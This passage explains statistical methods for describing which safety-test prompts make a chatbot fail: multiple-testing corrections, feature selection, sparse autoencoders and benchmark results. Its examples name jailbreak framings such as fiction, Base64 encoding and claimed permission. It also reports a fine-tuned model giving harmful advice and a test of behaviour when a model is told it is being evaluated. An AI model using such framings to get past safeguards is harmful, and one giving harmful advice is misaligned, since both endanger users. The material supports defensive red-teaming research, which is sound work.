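A description that is equally common among failing and passing prompts will rarely have a measured validity of exactly zero. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the description were really no more common among failing prompts. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, a description that is equally common in both groups is accepted 5% of the time. If all 60 candidates were like this, three would be accepted on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

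Real candidate descriptions aren't independent, because many fit nearly the same prompts. Their errors therefore occur together. The average is still three errors per run, but some runs produce none and others produce the same chance finding worded several ways, which can look like several findings that support each other.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 60 candidates, each p-value must be below 0.05/60 = 0.00083. This keeps the probability of accepting even one worthless description at or below 5%, however much the candidates overlap.

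To apply it to the fiction description, the developer uses the held-out half of the prompts. If the proportions hold, the description fits 60 of 200 failing prompts and 80 of 800 passing ones. The test divides the measured validity by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{f-p}{\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n_F}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n_P}}} = \frac{0.20}{0.034} \approx 5.9,$$

where $n_F$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of failing and passing held-out prompts. The one-sided p-value is about two in a billion, far below 0.00083.

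With 20 failing and 80 passing held-out prompts, the same proportions would be 6 of 20 and 8 of 80. Validity, coverage and the error ratio are unchanged, but the standard error grows to 0.108 and $z$ falls to about 1.9, for a p-value of 0.03. That would be enough if this were the only test, but the Bonferroni correction for 60 tests requires a $z$ of about 3.1. A common variant of the test, which pools the two groups to estimate the standard error, gives a $z$ of 2.3, which is also too low. To have an 80% chance of reaching the corrected threshold, the developer would need roughly 90 failing and 370 passing held-out prompts.

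The developer can also test fewer descriptions. Cutting 60 candidates to 15 relaxes the Bonferroni cut-off to 0.0033, as long as the developer chooses the 15 using only the exploration prompts. Sobhani and colleagues used this approach to compare human preferences between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus on ordinary chatbot questions. They proposed and filtered categories on 30% of the data, then tested the remaining five on the other 70%, or 537 questions. Only one category, requests to make a text more professional, passed the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.01. People preferred Llama's answer on 35% of these requests, compared with 52% of questions overall. The researchers still reported the other four categories as ideas for later study, which is reasonable if readers can tell which one passed.

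### Limiting the share of false findings

Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted descriptions that are false. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a rate $q$ and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q.$$

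The procedure accepts every description up to that rank. Suppose the six smallest of the 60 p-values are as follows, the rest are larger still and miss their cut-offs, and $q$ is 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (fiction) | 0.000000002 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00083 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.00083 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00083 | 0.0033 |
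| 5 | 0.0041 | 0.00083 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.00083 | 0.0050 |

Bonferroni accepts two descriptions and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five. The third misses its cut-off, but Benjamini–Hochberg still accepts it because the fifth meets its cut-off. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of leads that someone will follow up, while Bonferroni is the safer choice if each accepted description directly triggers an expensive change.

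The developer must also decide which tests to correct together. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a comparison of human and machine writing, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each family of 20 tests. A developer who tests 60 descriptions as typical of failing prompts and 60 as typical of passing ones has 120 tests in total. Treating them as two families of 60 controls the false discovery rate within each list, which makes sense if people will read the lists separately.

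If the most promising candidates come first, alpha-investing can use that order. It starts with an allowance for errors, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a tool that searches for groups of data on which a model does badly. The paper favors alpha-investing because the groups the tool tests first are more likely to be real problems. A language model's candidates have no such reliable order unless the developer first ranks them on exploration prompts.

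Benjamini–Hochberg's usual guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and overlapping descriptions may not qualify. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use a variant called eBH, which works for any kind of overlap. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 for a worthless description and grow with the evidence against chance. One conversion is $E = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, with $\kappa$ chosen in advance between 0 and 1. For $K$ candidates and a target rate $\alpha$, eBH accepts the $k$ descriptions with the largest e-values, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

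$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value.

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the fiction description has an e-value of about 11,000, and the next highest is 25. At a 5% false discovery rate with 60 candidates, a description needs an e-value of at least 1,200 to be accepted on its own, so eBH accepts only the fiction description. Madras and colleagues use a boosted version that is less strict, but it can still exclude descriptions of real differences.

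Madras and colleagues measured the effect of correcting for false discoveries on tasks in which one generative model looked for patterns in another's behavior. Without correction, 40–95% of the patterns that language-model methods reported were false. The researchers then gave each method half of its queries for proposing patterns and used the other half to test those patterns on new responses. With eBH, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. These figures are averages over tasks for text and image models, so they aren't error rates for safety prompts.

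Part of the loss occurs because eBH needs a limit on the number of candidates to be set before the search starts, and a high limit makes every test stricter. The paper's method, DISCO, sets the cut-off by the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it restricts how much earlier results can guide the choice of what to test next. It found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. A developer who always tests exactly 60 candidates would gain little from DISCO's cut-off, but one who keeps proposing candidates until the query budget runs out could gain more.

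### How D5 chose 13 discoveries

D5 first filters descriptions on exploration data, using a t-test to compare the verifier's answers for the two groups and dropping every description with a p-value above 0.001. That threshold is close to the Bonferroni cut-off for 60 candidates. If every candidate were worthless, about 81 would still pass by chance across all 675 comparison problems, with 60 candidates in each direction. D5 returned 3,296 descriptions, so chance in sampling texts can explain only a small share of them.

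A small p-value does not rule out verifier bias, because the t-test treats the verifier's answers as correct. The groups in D5's problems average about 17,000 texts, half of which are used for exploration. At that size, a description that fits about 30% of each group can pass with a validity of just over 0.02, and a slight verifier bias could produce a difference that large. Setting a minimum validity as well as a maximum p-value would guard against this.

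From the 3,296 descriptions, Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand for crowdworkers to check. Each had to be fully relevant to the user's goal, represent a likely use of the system, require no expert knowledge to judge, and seem likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 held-out texts. The researchers kept 13 of the 21, with p-values up to about 0.07, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%. All 21 came from general text, not safety prompts.

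The weakest of the 13 descriptions, about disasters and crimes in 2010 news headlines, has a p-value of 0.070. The standard cut-off at rank 13 of 21 is 13/21 × 0.10 = 0.062, so the usual rule would have kept 12. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would have kept seven.

The 10% figure is still valid with 21 hand-picked descriptions, provided that the researchers chose them without looking at the held-out results. About one of the 13 accepted descriptions might therefore be false. But the figure applies only to the 21 tested descriptions, not to the other 3,275. Because the researchers deliberately picked strong candidates, the acceptance rate of 13 out of 21 can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 are true. A random sample of 21 would have allowed such an estimate, though it would probably have produced fewer interesting examples.

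The result is also weaker than the system's own scores implied. Zhong and colleagues chose the number of texts so that each description would reach a p-value of 0.005 if the model's estimate of its validity were right. About 18 of the 21 should then have had p-values below 0.07. Only 13 were kept, which fits the other evidence that the model's estimates were too high. The eight rejected descriptions could still be true, because a real difference smaller than the model estimated could easily miss the cut-off with so few texts.

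Hand-picking descriptions after the held-out test would be a serious mistake, because the correction for multiple testing has to count every description tested on the held-out prompts, including those that nobody wants to report. Suppose a developer tests 60 worthless descriptions and keeps the five with the smallest p-values. On average, these would be about 0.016, 0.033, 0.049, 0.066 and 0.082. If the developer then applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% as though there had been only five tests, the cut-offs would be 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and all five descriptions would pass.

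### Removing near-duplicates

Several accepted descriptions may express the same finding. Sobhani and colleagues convert each category's title into an embedding and remove a category if its cosine similarity to another is above 0.82 (1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction). A developer can do this before the expensive checks because it doesn't require the verifier. But similarly worded descriptions can differ in meaning. "States a harmful purpose" and "states a harmless purpose" could have similar embeddings even though few prompts fit both.

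Two descriptions can be compared more directly using the verifier's answers. Suppose "names a character" fits 110 of the 400 failing prompts, and 100 of those also fit "presents the request as fiction". If 130 failing prompts fit at least one of the two descriptions, the overlap is 100/130, or 77%. A developer who merges descriptions with more than, say, 70% overlap would merge these two, even though their embeddings might not be very similar.

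Two descriptions that overlap heavily can still refer to different features of a prompt. A named character and a fictional frame, for example, can be changed separately, and either could be the one that affects whether the prompt fails. Listing "names a character" under the fiction description is better than deleting it, because someone can then test the two separately.

### Adding descriptions by the new failures they cover

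Ranking by validity can fill a short list with overlapping descriptions. Suppose "names a character" also fits 184 passing prompts, for a validity of 0.16, and "gives a professional reason for asking" fits 80 failing and 200 passing prompts, for a validity of 0.075. Fiction and the named character rank highest by validity and together cover 130 failures. If only 20 of the 80 failing prompts with a professional reason are also fiction, fiction and the professional reason together cover 180 failures.

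A simple procedure starts with one description and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new failures. After fiction, the professional reason adds 60 failures and the named character adds 10. The developer also has to count the new passing prompts each description adds, because otherwise the procedure would always favor one that fits nearly every prompt, such as "uses full sentences". If 40 of the 200 passing prompts with a professional reason are also fiction, the description adds 60 failing and 160 passing prompts. Their failure rate is 27%, compared with 16% for all prompts outside fiction, so the description still helps. The two descriptions leave 220 failures uncovered, and the proposer can read the exploration prompts among them in another round.

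Adding one description at a time can miss a better combination. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, choose the whole set at once. Their system sorts a collection of texts into a fixed number of groups, each with a description, and tries to have every text fit exactly one. If a text fits $m$ of the chosen descriptions, its cost is

$$\text{cost}(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m=0,\\ 0 & m=1,\\ \lambda(m-1) & m>1,\end{cases}$$

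where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for overlap. Integer linear programming, a standard method for optimizing yes-or-no choices, looks for the set with the lowest total cost. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for most datasets and 0.3 for two that have many groups.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ on the 400 failing prompts, fiction and the named character get a penalty of 270 for missed prompts plus 50 for overlap, or 320. Fiction and the professional reason get 220 + 10 = 230, so the method selects that pair over the first. However, the method was designed to organize one collection of texts and doesn't use the passing prompts, so the developer would first have to remove descriptions whose error ratio is close to the test's average. A smaller $\lambda$ might also suit safety prompts, since a jailbreak often combines several tricks and can reasonably fit more than one description.

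### Fitting several descriptions together

Neither method shows whether a description still predicts failure once the others are known. A logistic regression can do this by giving each description a weight:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid x)}{P(\text{pass}\mid x)} = w_0 + w_1T(h_1,x) + \dots + w_KT(h_K,x).$$

Suppose 133 of the 184 passing prompts with a named character are fiction. Fiction prompts then fail 43% of the time and other prompts fail 16% of the time, whether or not they have a named character. The regression gives fiction a weight of about 1.35 and the named character a weight of about zero, even though the named character has a validity of 0.16 by itself.

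In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the search for descriptions part of the fitting. Their method starts with $K$ descriptions and estimates the weights. It then finds the description whose removal would hurt the fit least and looks for a replacement while keeping the others fixed.

A sentence can't be improved by small numerical steps, so the method temporarily replaces it with a direction in the space of text embeddings and adjusts that direction to improve the fit. A language model then receives texts sorted by how closely they match the direction and proposes descriptions of those near the top. The method keeps the five descriptions that best match the direction, tries each in the regression and chooses the one that fits best. Because the regression also includes the existing descriptions, a new one gets credit mainly for what they leave unexplained.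 The method repeats this cycle ten times.

In a test on 5,000 news articles with known topics, locations and languages, this replacement step raised the average F1 score between the learned and true descriptions from 0.58 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to human preferences between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, with $K = 3$. People were more likely to prefer Llama if a request "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and less likely if it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The last two overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions are sometimes redundant. Neither application used safety prompts, and the researchers found the method slow because a language model has to check every new candidate against every text.

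The developer can also include known factors in the regression, which gives some of the benefit of matching without discarding prompts. If the regression already includes the type of harm, a description such as "names a chemical" gets credit only for failures that the type of harm doesn't explain. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses this approach to select text features, which a language model then puts into words.

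With many candidate descriptions, an L1 penalty can shrink most of the weights to zero and leave a short list. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so they need careful interpretation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that these weights are biased and depend on how many features are in the model. It ranks features by their median position across several fits rather than from a single fit. Whatever the method, the final set still needs to be tested on held-out prompts.

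### Rare failures

A description's validity can't exceed its coverage, so ranking by validity puts rare failures near the bottom even when they are severe. Of the 14 prompts that fit the Base64 description, 12 fail, but its validity is only 0.03, lower than the 0.05 for "uses full sentences". Choosing descriptions by how many new failures they cover has the same drawback, and so does setting a minimum group size. Sobhani and colleagues, for example, considered only categories with more than 16 questions.

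The choice of significance test also matters more for small groups. Suppose the held-out half contains seven Base64 prompts, six failing and one passing. The $z$ formula gives about 2.4 and a p-value of 0.009, which is above the Bonferroni cut-off for 60 candidates. But the formula is inaccurate for such small counts. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly. If seven of the 1,000 held-out prompts were chosen at random, at least six would be failing prompts only 0.035% of the time, so the p-value is 0.00035, which is below the cut-off.

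A safety team can keep a separate list of descriptions ranked by failure rate, evaluate them with an exact test, and count them in the same correction. A description that fits only two or three held-out prompts may not meet the corrected threshold even if all of them fail, because three failures out of three have a p-value of about 0.008. The developer can then write more prompts of that kind and run them through the chatbot, which takes little work when the description is as specific as "encodes the request in Base64".

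## Starting from learned text features instead of raw samples

The verifier can only check descriptions that the proposer generates, and the proposer generates most of them from a small sample. Some newer methods find the differences before using a language model to describe them. Software first records thousands of properties of every prompt, simple statistics identify the properties that differ most between the failing and passing groups, and the language model then only has to put those differences into words.

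### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in that list is hard to interpret because the model uses it for many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It turns the activations $x$ into a new list $a$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

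$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the $W$s and $b$s so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while only a few entries of $a$ are nonzero for any one token. Under that restriction, the entries, called features, tend to correspond to single concepts. One feature might fire (take a nonzero value) on mentions of dogs and another on citations in scientific papers.

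The features are learned without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. A language model then labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

### From features to descriptions

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and three colleagues, starts by running every text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire had already trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on this model's activations from chatbot conversations. The reader doesn't have to be the target model. Its features describe the text, so they don't directly show what happened inside the target model when it failed.

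For each text, the method takes each feature's highest value across all tokens, then records whether the feature fired at all. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a forum post about the same project, compares features to tags on each text. The method assigns tens of thousands of tags in one pass over a prompt, whereas a verifier needs a separate question for each description.

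The next step is to calculate each feature's gap, which is validity with the feature in place of the verifier. Suppose a very small test has 10 failing and 20 passing prompts, and four of the features fire as follows:

| Feature label | Failing (of 10) | Passing (of 20) | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Characters speaking in a scene | 6 | 4 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Names of chemicals | 3 | 2 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
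| Numbered steps | 5 | 10 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.00 |
| Polite closing phrases | 1 | 8 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |

The first feature is the most promising candidate for describing failing prompts, and the last is typical of passing prompts. No language model has compared the two groups yet.

Jiang and colleagues take up to 200 features with the largest gaps, leaving out any with a gap below 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, writes a new label for each feature from ten texts on which it fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it doesn't. The model then receives the new labels, the gaps and a pair of example texts for each feature, and combines them into at most ten distinct descriptions. Its instructions are to ignore any feature whose label doesn't match the marked tokens. In the small test, it might describe the first feature as "asks for a scene in which characters speak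 to each other".

The last step is the usual one: a language-model judge checks each description against every text. The features only replace the proposer's sample.

### Tests against direct comparison

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether the features recover known differences. For one dataset, they compared movie descriptions from each genre with 500 from other genres. For the other, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, and they compared each rewritten set with the originals. GPT-5 then scored the top five features against the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both groups directly and described the main difference in one sentence.

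| | Movie genres | Tones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Features | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 reading both groups | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Direct reading was clearly better on genres and about equal on tones. The scoring may also have helped the features, since the grader is instructed to use the closest match when there are several items, which gives five features more chances to match than one sentence.

The features did better when nobody knew the differences in advance. Jiang and colleagues tested this by comparing chatbot responses in three settings. First, they looked for what set each of three models, including Grok 4, apart from nine others on 1,000 prompts. Second, they compared LLaVA-NeXT with the model it was fine-tuned from. Third, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 2,000 coding problems with and without a message saying that it was being evaluated or deployed. In the two language-model baselines,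 Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between responses to the same prompt, and a second step either summarized or clustered those lists.

On average, the descriptions from features had larger frequency differences, as measured by the judge. With many models, more of these descriptions also passed the judge's check, and together they covered more of the target model's distinctive responses. With only two sets of responses, pass rates were similar and coverage was similar or slightly worse. Failing and passing prompts are two groups, so a developer should expect results closer to those of the two-set comparison. Even with many models, both methods could produce the same best finding. The features showed that Grok 4 offers further help more often than any other model, by 46.3 percentage points, and the clustering baseline found nearly the same habit, with a difference of 46.1 points.

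The features used fewer tokens in every setting:

| Comparison | Features | Summarized differences | Clustered differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Fine-tuned against original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without a test message | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The method saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because the reader processes each response once and the method reuses the result, while the baselines process the responses again for each comparison. For two groups, the method uses roughly half as many tokens. These totals include only the tokens used to write descriptions, not those used for the judge's checks, and they combine tokens from models with different prices.

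The baselines also had an advantage that a safety test usually lacks, because each response was paired with another response to the same prompt. A failing prompt has no such pairing unless the developer has matched it with a passing version of the same request.

### A stronger language-model baseline

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline. Like most of the earlier tests, it compares two models' responses to the same prompts, not two groups of prompts. Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

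The feature method now reads the prompt along with the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?" It still counts only features that activate on the response. The number of descriptions also increased from 10 to 40.

In the language-model baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of responses. Before clustering the differences, the pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" fall into the same cluster. Gemini then writes one description for each cluster. The pipeline assigns the description to the model named in most of the cluster's differences, but drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

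Both methods used 1,000 real chatbot prompts to find differences and 500 held-out prompts to test them. For each description, a judge saw two responses without knowing which model the description was about, and answered "A", "B" or "neither". Frequency is the share of pairs for which the judge chose a response. Accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the description. Kempf and colleagues separate the two because the usual score combines them:

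$$\text{frequency difference} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as a behavior that appears in every pair and identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

The same split works for safety prompts if the developer draws random pairs of one failing and one passing prompt. With the shares from the clinic example, 30% and 10%, a description fits only the failing prompt in 27% of pairs and only the passing one in 7%. Its frequency is 34%, its accuracy is 79%, and the combined score is 0.20, the same as the validity.

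Three other language models rated each description from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was and for how abstract it was. Kempf and colleagues also report the acceptance rate, the share of descriptions that the judge confirmed on the data they came from.

In the first comparison, one version of a small Qwen model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. In the second, a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed that its user was a woman. The third compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some of the descriptions, shortened, were:

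| Models | Method | Description | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Features | Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple, confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | Language model | Gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini | Language model | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
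| Gemini | Features | Uses pipe and hyphen characters to lay out tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | Features | Uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% |

Overall, Kempf and colleagues found the methods similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The features were more accurate on the Gemini releases (72.3% against 63.4% on average) and were rated slightly more interesting on Qwen. The language model usually had a higher acceptance rate, and its descriptions were more abstract in all three comparisons (for Gemma, an average rating of 4.17 against 2.71 for the features).

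A more abstract description isn't always better, but the feature method missed a basic difference in response length between the fine-tuned Qwen model, which averaged 68 tokens, and the original, which averaged 496. Only the language-model method reported this. Length is hard to detect with a method that records whether each concept appears anywhere in a text, though for Gemma the features did pick up shorter answers through what happened near the end of the response.

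Neither method detected that Gemma assumed the user was female. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal this assumption, and even on those, each version of Gemma made the assumption less than 7% of the time. Better descriptions wouldn't have helped, because the test prompts rarely triggered the behavior.

These results suggest that a language model reading safety prompts may be better at describing a broad framing, such as pretending to have permission, while features may be better at describing unusual symbols, formatting or encodings that the language model might skip over. This is a guess based on tests on responses, since neither paper compares the two approaches on failing and passing prompts.

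### Choosing features that predict the label

Ranking features by gap treats each one separately, so the 200 largest gaps may include many versions of the same difference. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that chooses features as a set. It also trains its own autoencoder on the user's dataset, so the features reflect that kind of text. The autoencoder uses one embedding per text instead of activations for each token. The smallest real dataset in the paper had 8,800 training examples, but the autoencoder's training doesn't use labels, so a developer with only 2,000 labeled prompts could add unlabeled ones.

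HypotheSAEs then predicts the label from all the features at once, using a regression with an L1 penalty. It adjusts the penalty until exactly the desired number of features remains.

For each remaining feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate the feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and suggests several labels. A smaller model tests each label on 200 more texts, and HypotheSAEs keeps the label that best predicts which of those texts activate the feature strongly.

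Movva and colleagues prove a result about why good labels matter. Let $S$ be the difference in failure rate between the prompts that have a property and those that don't. Then

$$S(\text{label}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\text{smaller share of prompts without the property}}.$$

Precision and recall measure how closely the prompts that fit the label match the prompts on which the feature fires. The denominator is the share of prompts on which the feature doesn't fire or the share that don't fit the label, whichever is smaller.

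Suppose a feature fires on 14% of prompts, and that 43% of those prompts fail, compared with 16% of the others. Its $S$ is 0.27. If precision and recall are both 0.9, then $\delta$ is 0.1/0.86, or about 0.12, and the label must have an $S$ of at least 0.15. If both are 0.7, $\delta$ is 0.35 and the result guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, so the label might still do well, but the developer would have to check it.

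The main tests involved finding features that predict clicks on news headlines, restaurant ratings, and the party of a speaker in Congress. Of 60 descriptions from HypotheSAEs, 45 were statistically significant on held-out data, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. HypotheSAEs also matched the known topics of encyclopedia articles and congressional bills better, by at least 0.06 in F1. It was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. None of the datasets contained safety prompts.

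### Rare patterns

The strongest reason to use features is that they cover every text, so a rare pattern can't be missed just because it wasn't in the sample. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the related task of finding two properties that tend to occur together. They hid small sets of texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 10,000 ordinary ones. The features recovered the combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the texts in batches of 1,000, was unreliable. When 0.5% of the texts had the Croatian combination, Gemini reported it in two of ten batches, and at 1%, in one of ten.

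Ranking features by gap can lose this advantage. In the invented test, a perfect feature for Base64 would have a gap of 0.029, below the 0.03 minimum, so the method would discard it. Features therefore need a separate ranking by failure rate, as descriptions do.

Testing tens of thousands of features can also produce many false findings. Suppose 1,000 unrelated features each fire on 30% of both groups. With 200 failing and 800 passing exploration prompts, the largest gap will typically be about 0.12 by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes pairing such features with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. These tests are possible because an autoencoder trained on other text has a fixed list of features before anyone looks at the data. Bonferroni, the simplest correction, would require a p-value below 0.0000008 for the 61,521 labeled features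 in Goodfire's autoencoder. It is easier to choose features on the exploration prompts and correct only for the ten or so descriptions that are tested on the held-out prompts.

### Missing features and wrong labels

A concept without a feature can't appear in the results, however common it is. Jiang and colleagues repeated some tests with a smaller reader, Gemma 2 2B, and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. They found none of the hidden combinations, probably because the autoencoder often lacked the relevant features. For example, no label mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

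For safety prompts, the gaps may be in the worst place. Goodfire's autoencoder has about 4,000 fewer labeled features than its full size, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. A feature for a particular weapon or drug might therefore be absent. Features for framing and style are less likely to be, but their quality varies. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues used features to search chatbot prompts for particular properties, and compared the results with a search based on ordinary text embeddings. A score of 1 means that every matching prompt ranked ahead of all the others. These are the three properties on which features gained the most and the three on which they lost the most:

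| Property of the prompt | Features | Ordinary embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixes languages | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Asks for a summary | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Contains emojis | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Asks for a fictional story | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Asks a philosophical question | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Asks for humor | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Fiction had the largest loss. The top feature for that search was labeled "The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant", which could also cover an advertisement or a poem. The search chose features by their labels, so a better feature may exist under a misleading label. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that this autoencoder would find "presents the request as fiction".

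Features can also be unreliable. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using features did no better than those using the model's original activations. They argue that such results matter less for discovery than for detection. Once a feature has suggested a description, a language model can check that description directly against the texts, without using the feature.

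That argument covers false leads but not missed ones. Suppose a feature fires on only half of the prompts that present the request as fiction, and on no others. If the description's true validity is 0.15, the feature's gap is only 0.075. The feature may then fall outside the top 200, in which case the verifier never receives the description.

Differences in prompt length can also mislead, because a feature counts as present in a prompt if it fires on a single token. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in 1,000 will appear in about 6% of 60-token prompts and 45% of 600-token prompts. If failing prompts are mostly long jailbreaks, many unrelated features will therefore seem typical of failure. The developer can compare prompts of similar length, or count a feature only if it fires on a minimum share of the tokens. Very long jailbreaks also need separate treatment because the service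 that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens.

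## How often the pipelines recover a known difference

A pipeline can return convincing descriptions and still miss the difference that matters. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a pipeline two groups of texts with a known difference and checking whether its descriptions include it. The main published tests use topics, synthetic texts and exam questions, so their results don't measure how often pipelines succeed on safety prompts.

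### The 54 classification tasks

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 54 tasks that each divide texts into two classes by topic, political stance, grammar or some other property. Each task came with human-written descriptions of one class, 2.2 on average. They gave the system texts from both classes but withheld these descriptions, and it returned the five descriptions it ranked highest.

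The researchers first scored the candidates with BERTscore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. The best version of the system got 0.930 and the worst got 0.899, a gap too small to interpret. They then rated all 1,350 descriptions from five versions by hand, without knowing which version had written which description:

| Rating | Meaning | Human-written description | System's description |
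|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly the same meaning | "is against feminism" | "is a criticism of feminism" |
| B | Close but different | "is about math or science" | "is about science" |
| C | Correlated, but different in meaning | "describes a situation where people need shelter" | "is about earthquake" |
| D | Unrelated | "is related to infrastructure" | "mentions natural disaster" |

Each task counts once, under the best rating that any of its five descriptions received. In the results, 13B and 175B are the sizes of the GPT-3 proposer, in billions of parameters:

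| Version | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 175B, trained, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| 13B, trained, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| 13B, untrained, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| 13B, untrained, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Only the 302 training descriptions, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

The verifier, the training and the larger model each raised the success rate. The control in the last row can't write new descriptions, but it still came close on 19% of the tasks, so some of the 54 differences are evidently common enough to appear on a list written for another purpose.

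A rating of C would be a serious miss in a safety test. If a target model fails because a request is written as fiction, the description "names a character" might separate failing from passing prompts fairly well, but it would lead the developer to the wrong feature.

Allowing five descriptions is reasonable because two groups usually differ in more than one way and a user can read a short list, but it also raises the score. The best version's success rate is 76% with five descriptions, 74% with two and 59% with only the top-ranked one. The number of A ratings falls more sharply, from 31 tasks with five descriptions to 26 with two and 13 with one. In 18 tasks, therefore, the verifier ranked a less accurate description above one that had mostly the right meaning. The 13B version got 14 A ratings with its top description alone, so the larger model leads on A ratings only when lower-ranked descriptions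 also count.

The human-written descriptions are also sometimes wrong. Two of the best version's six D ratings come from the dataset of film reviews and plot summaries, where the system's descriptions were more accurate than the human ones.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the system with one of their own researchers, who read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia text, wrote a description of each cluster, and then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowdworkers judging which of two sentences better fit a description chose the one from the cluster 80% of the time with the system's descriptions and 77% with the researcher's. With ten clusters and a single expert, this shows only that the two were roughly comparable.

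All of these figures are out of date, because current models are far more capable than GPT-3. The tasks were easy in one respect, because the human-written description is supposed to fit nearly every text in one class and few in the other. The differences between failing and passing prompts are likely to be much smaller.

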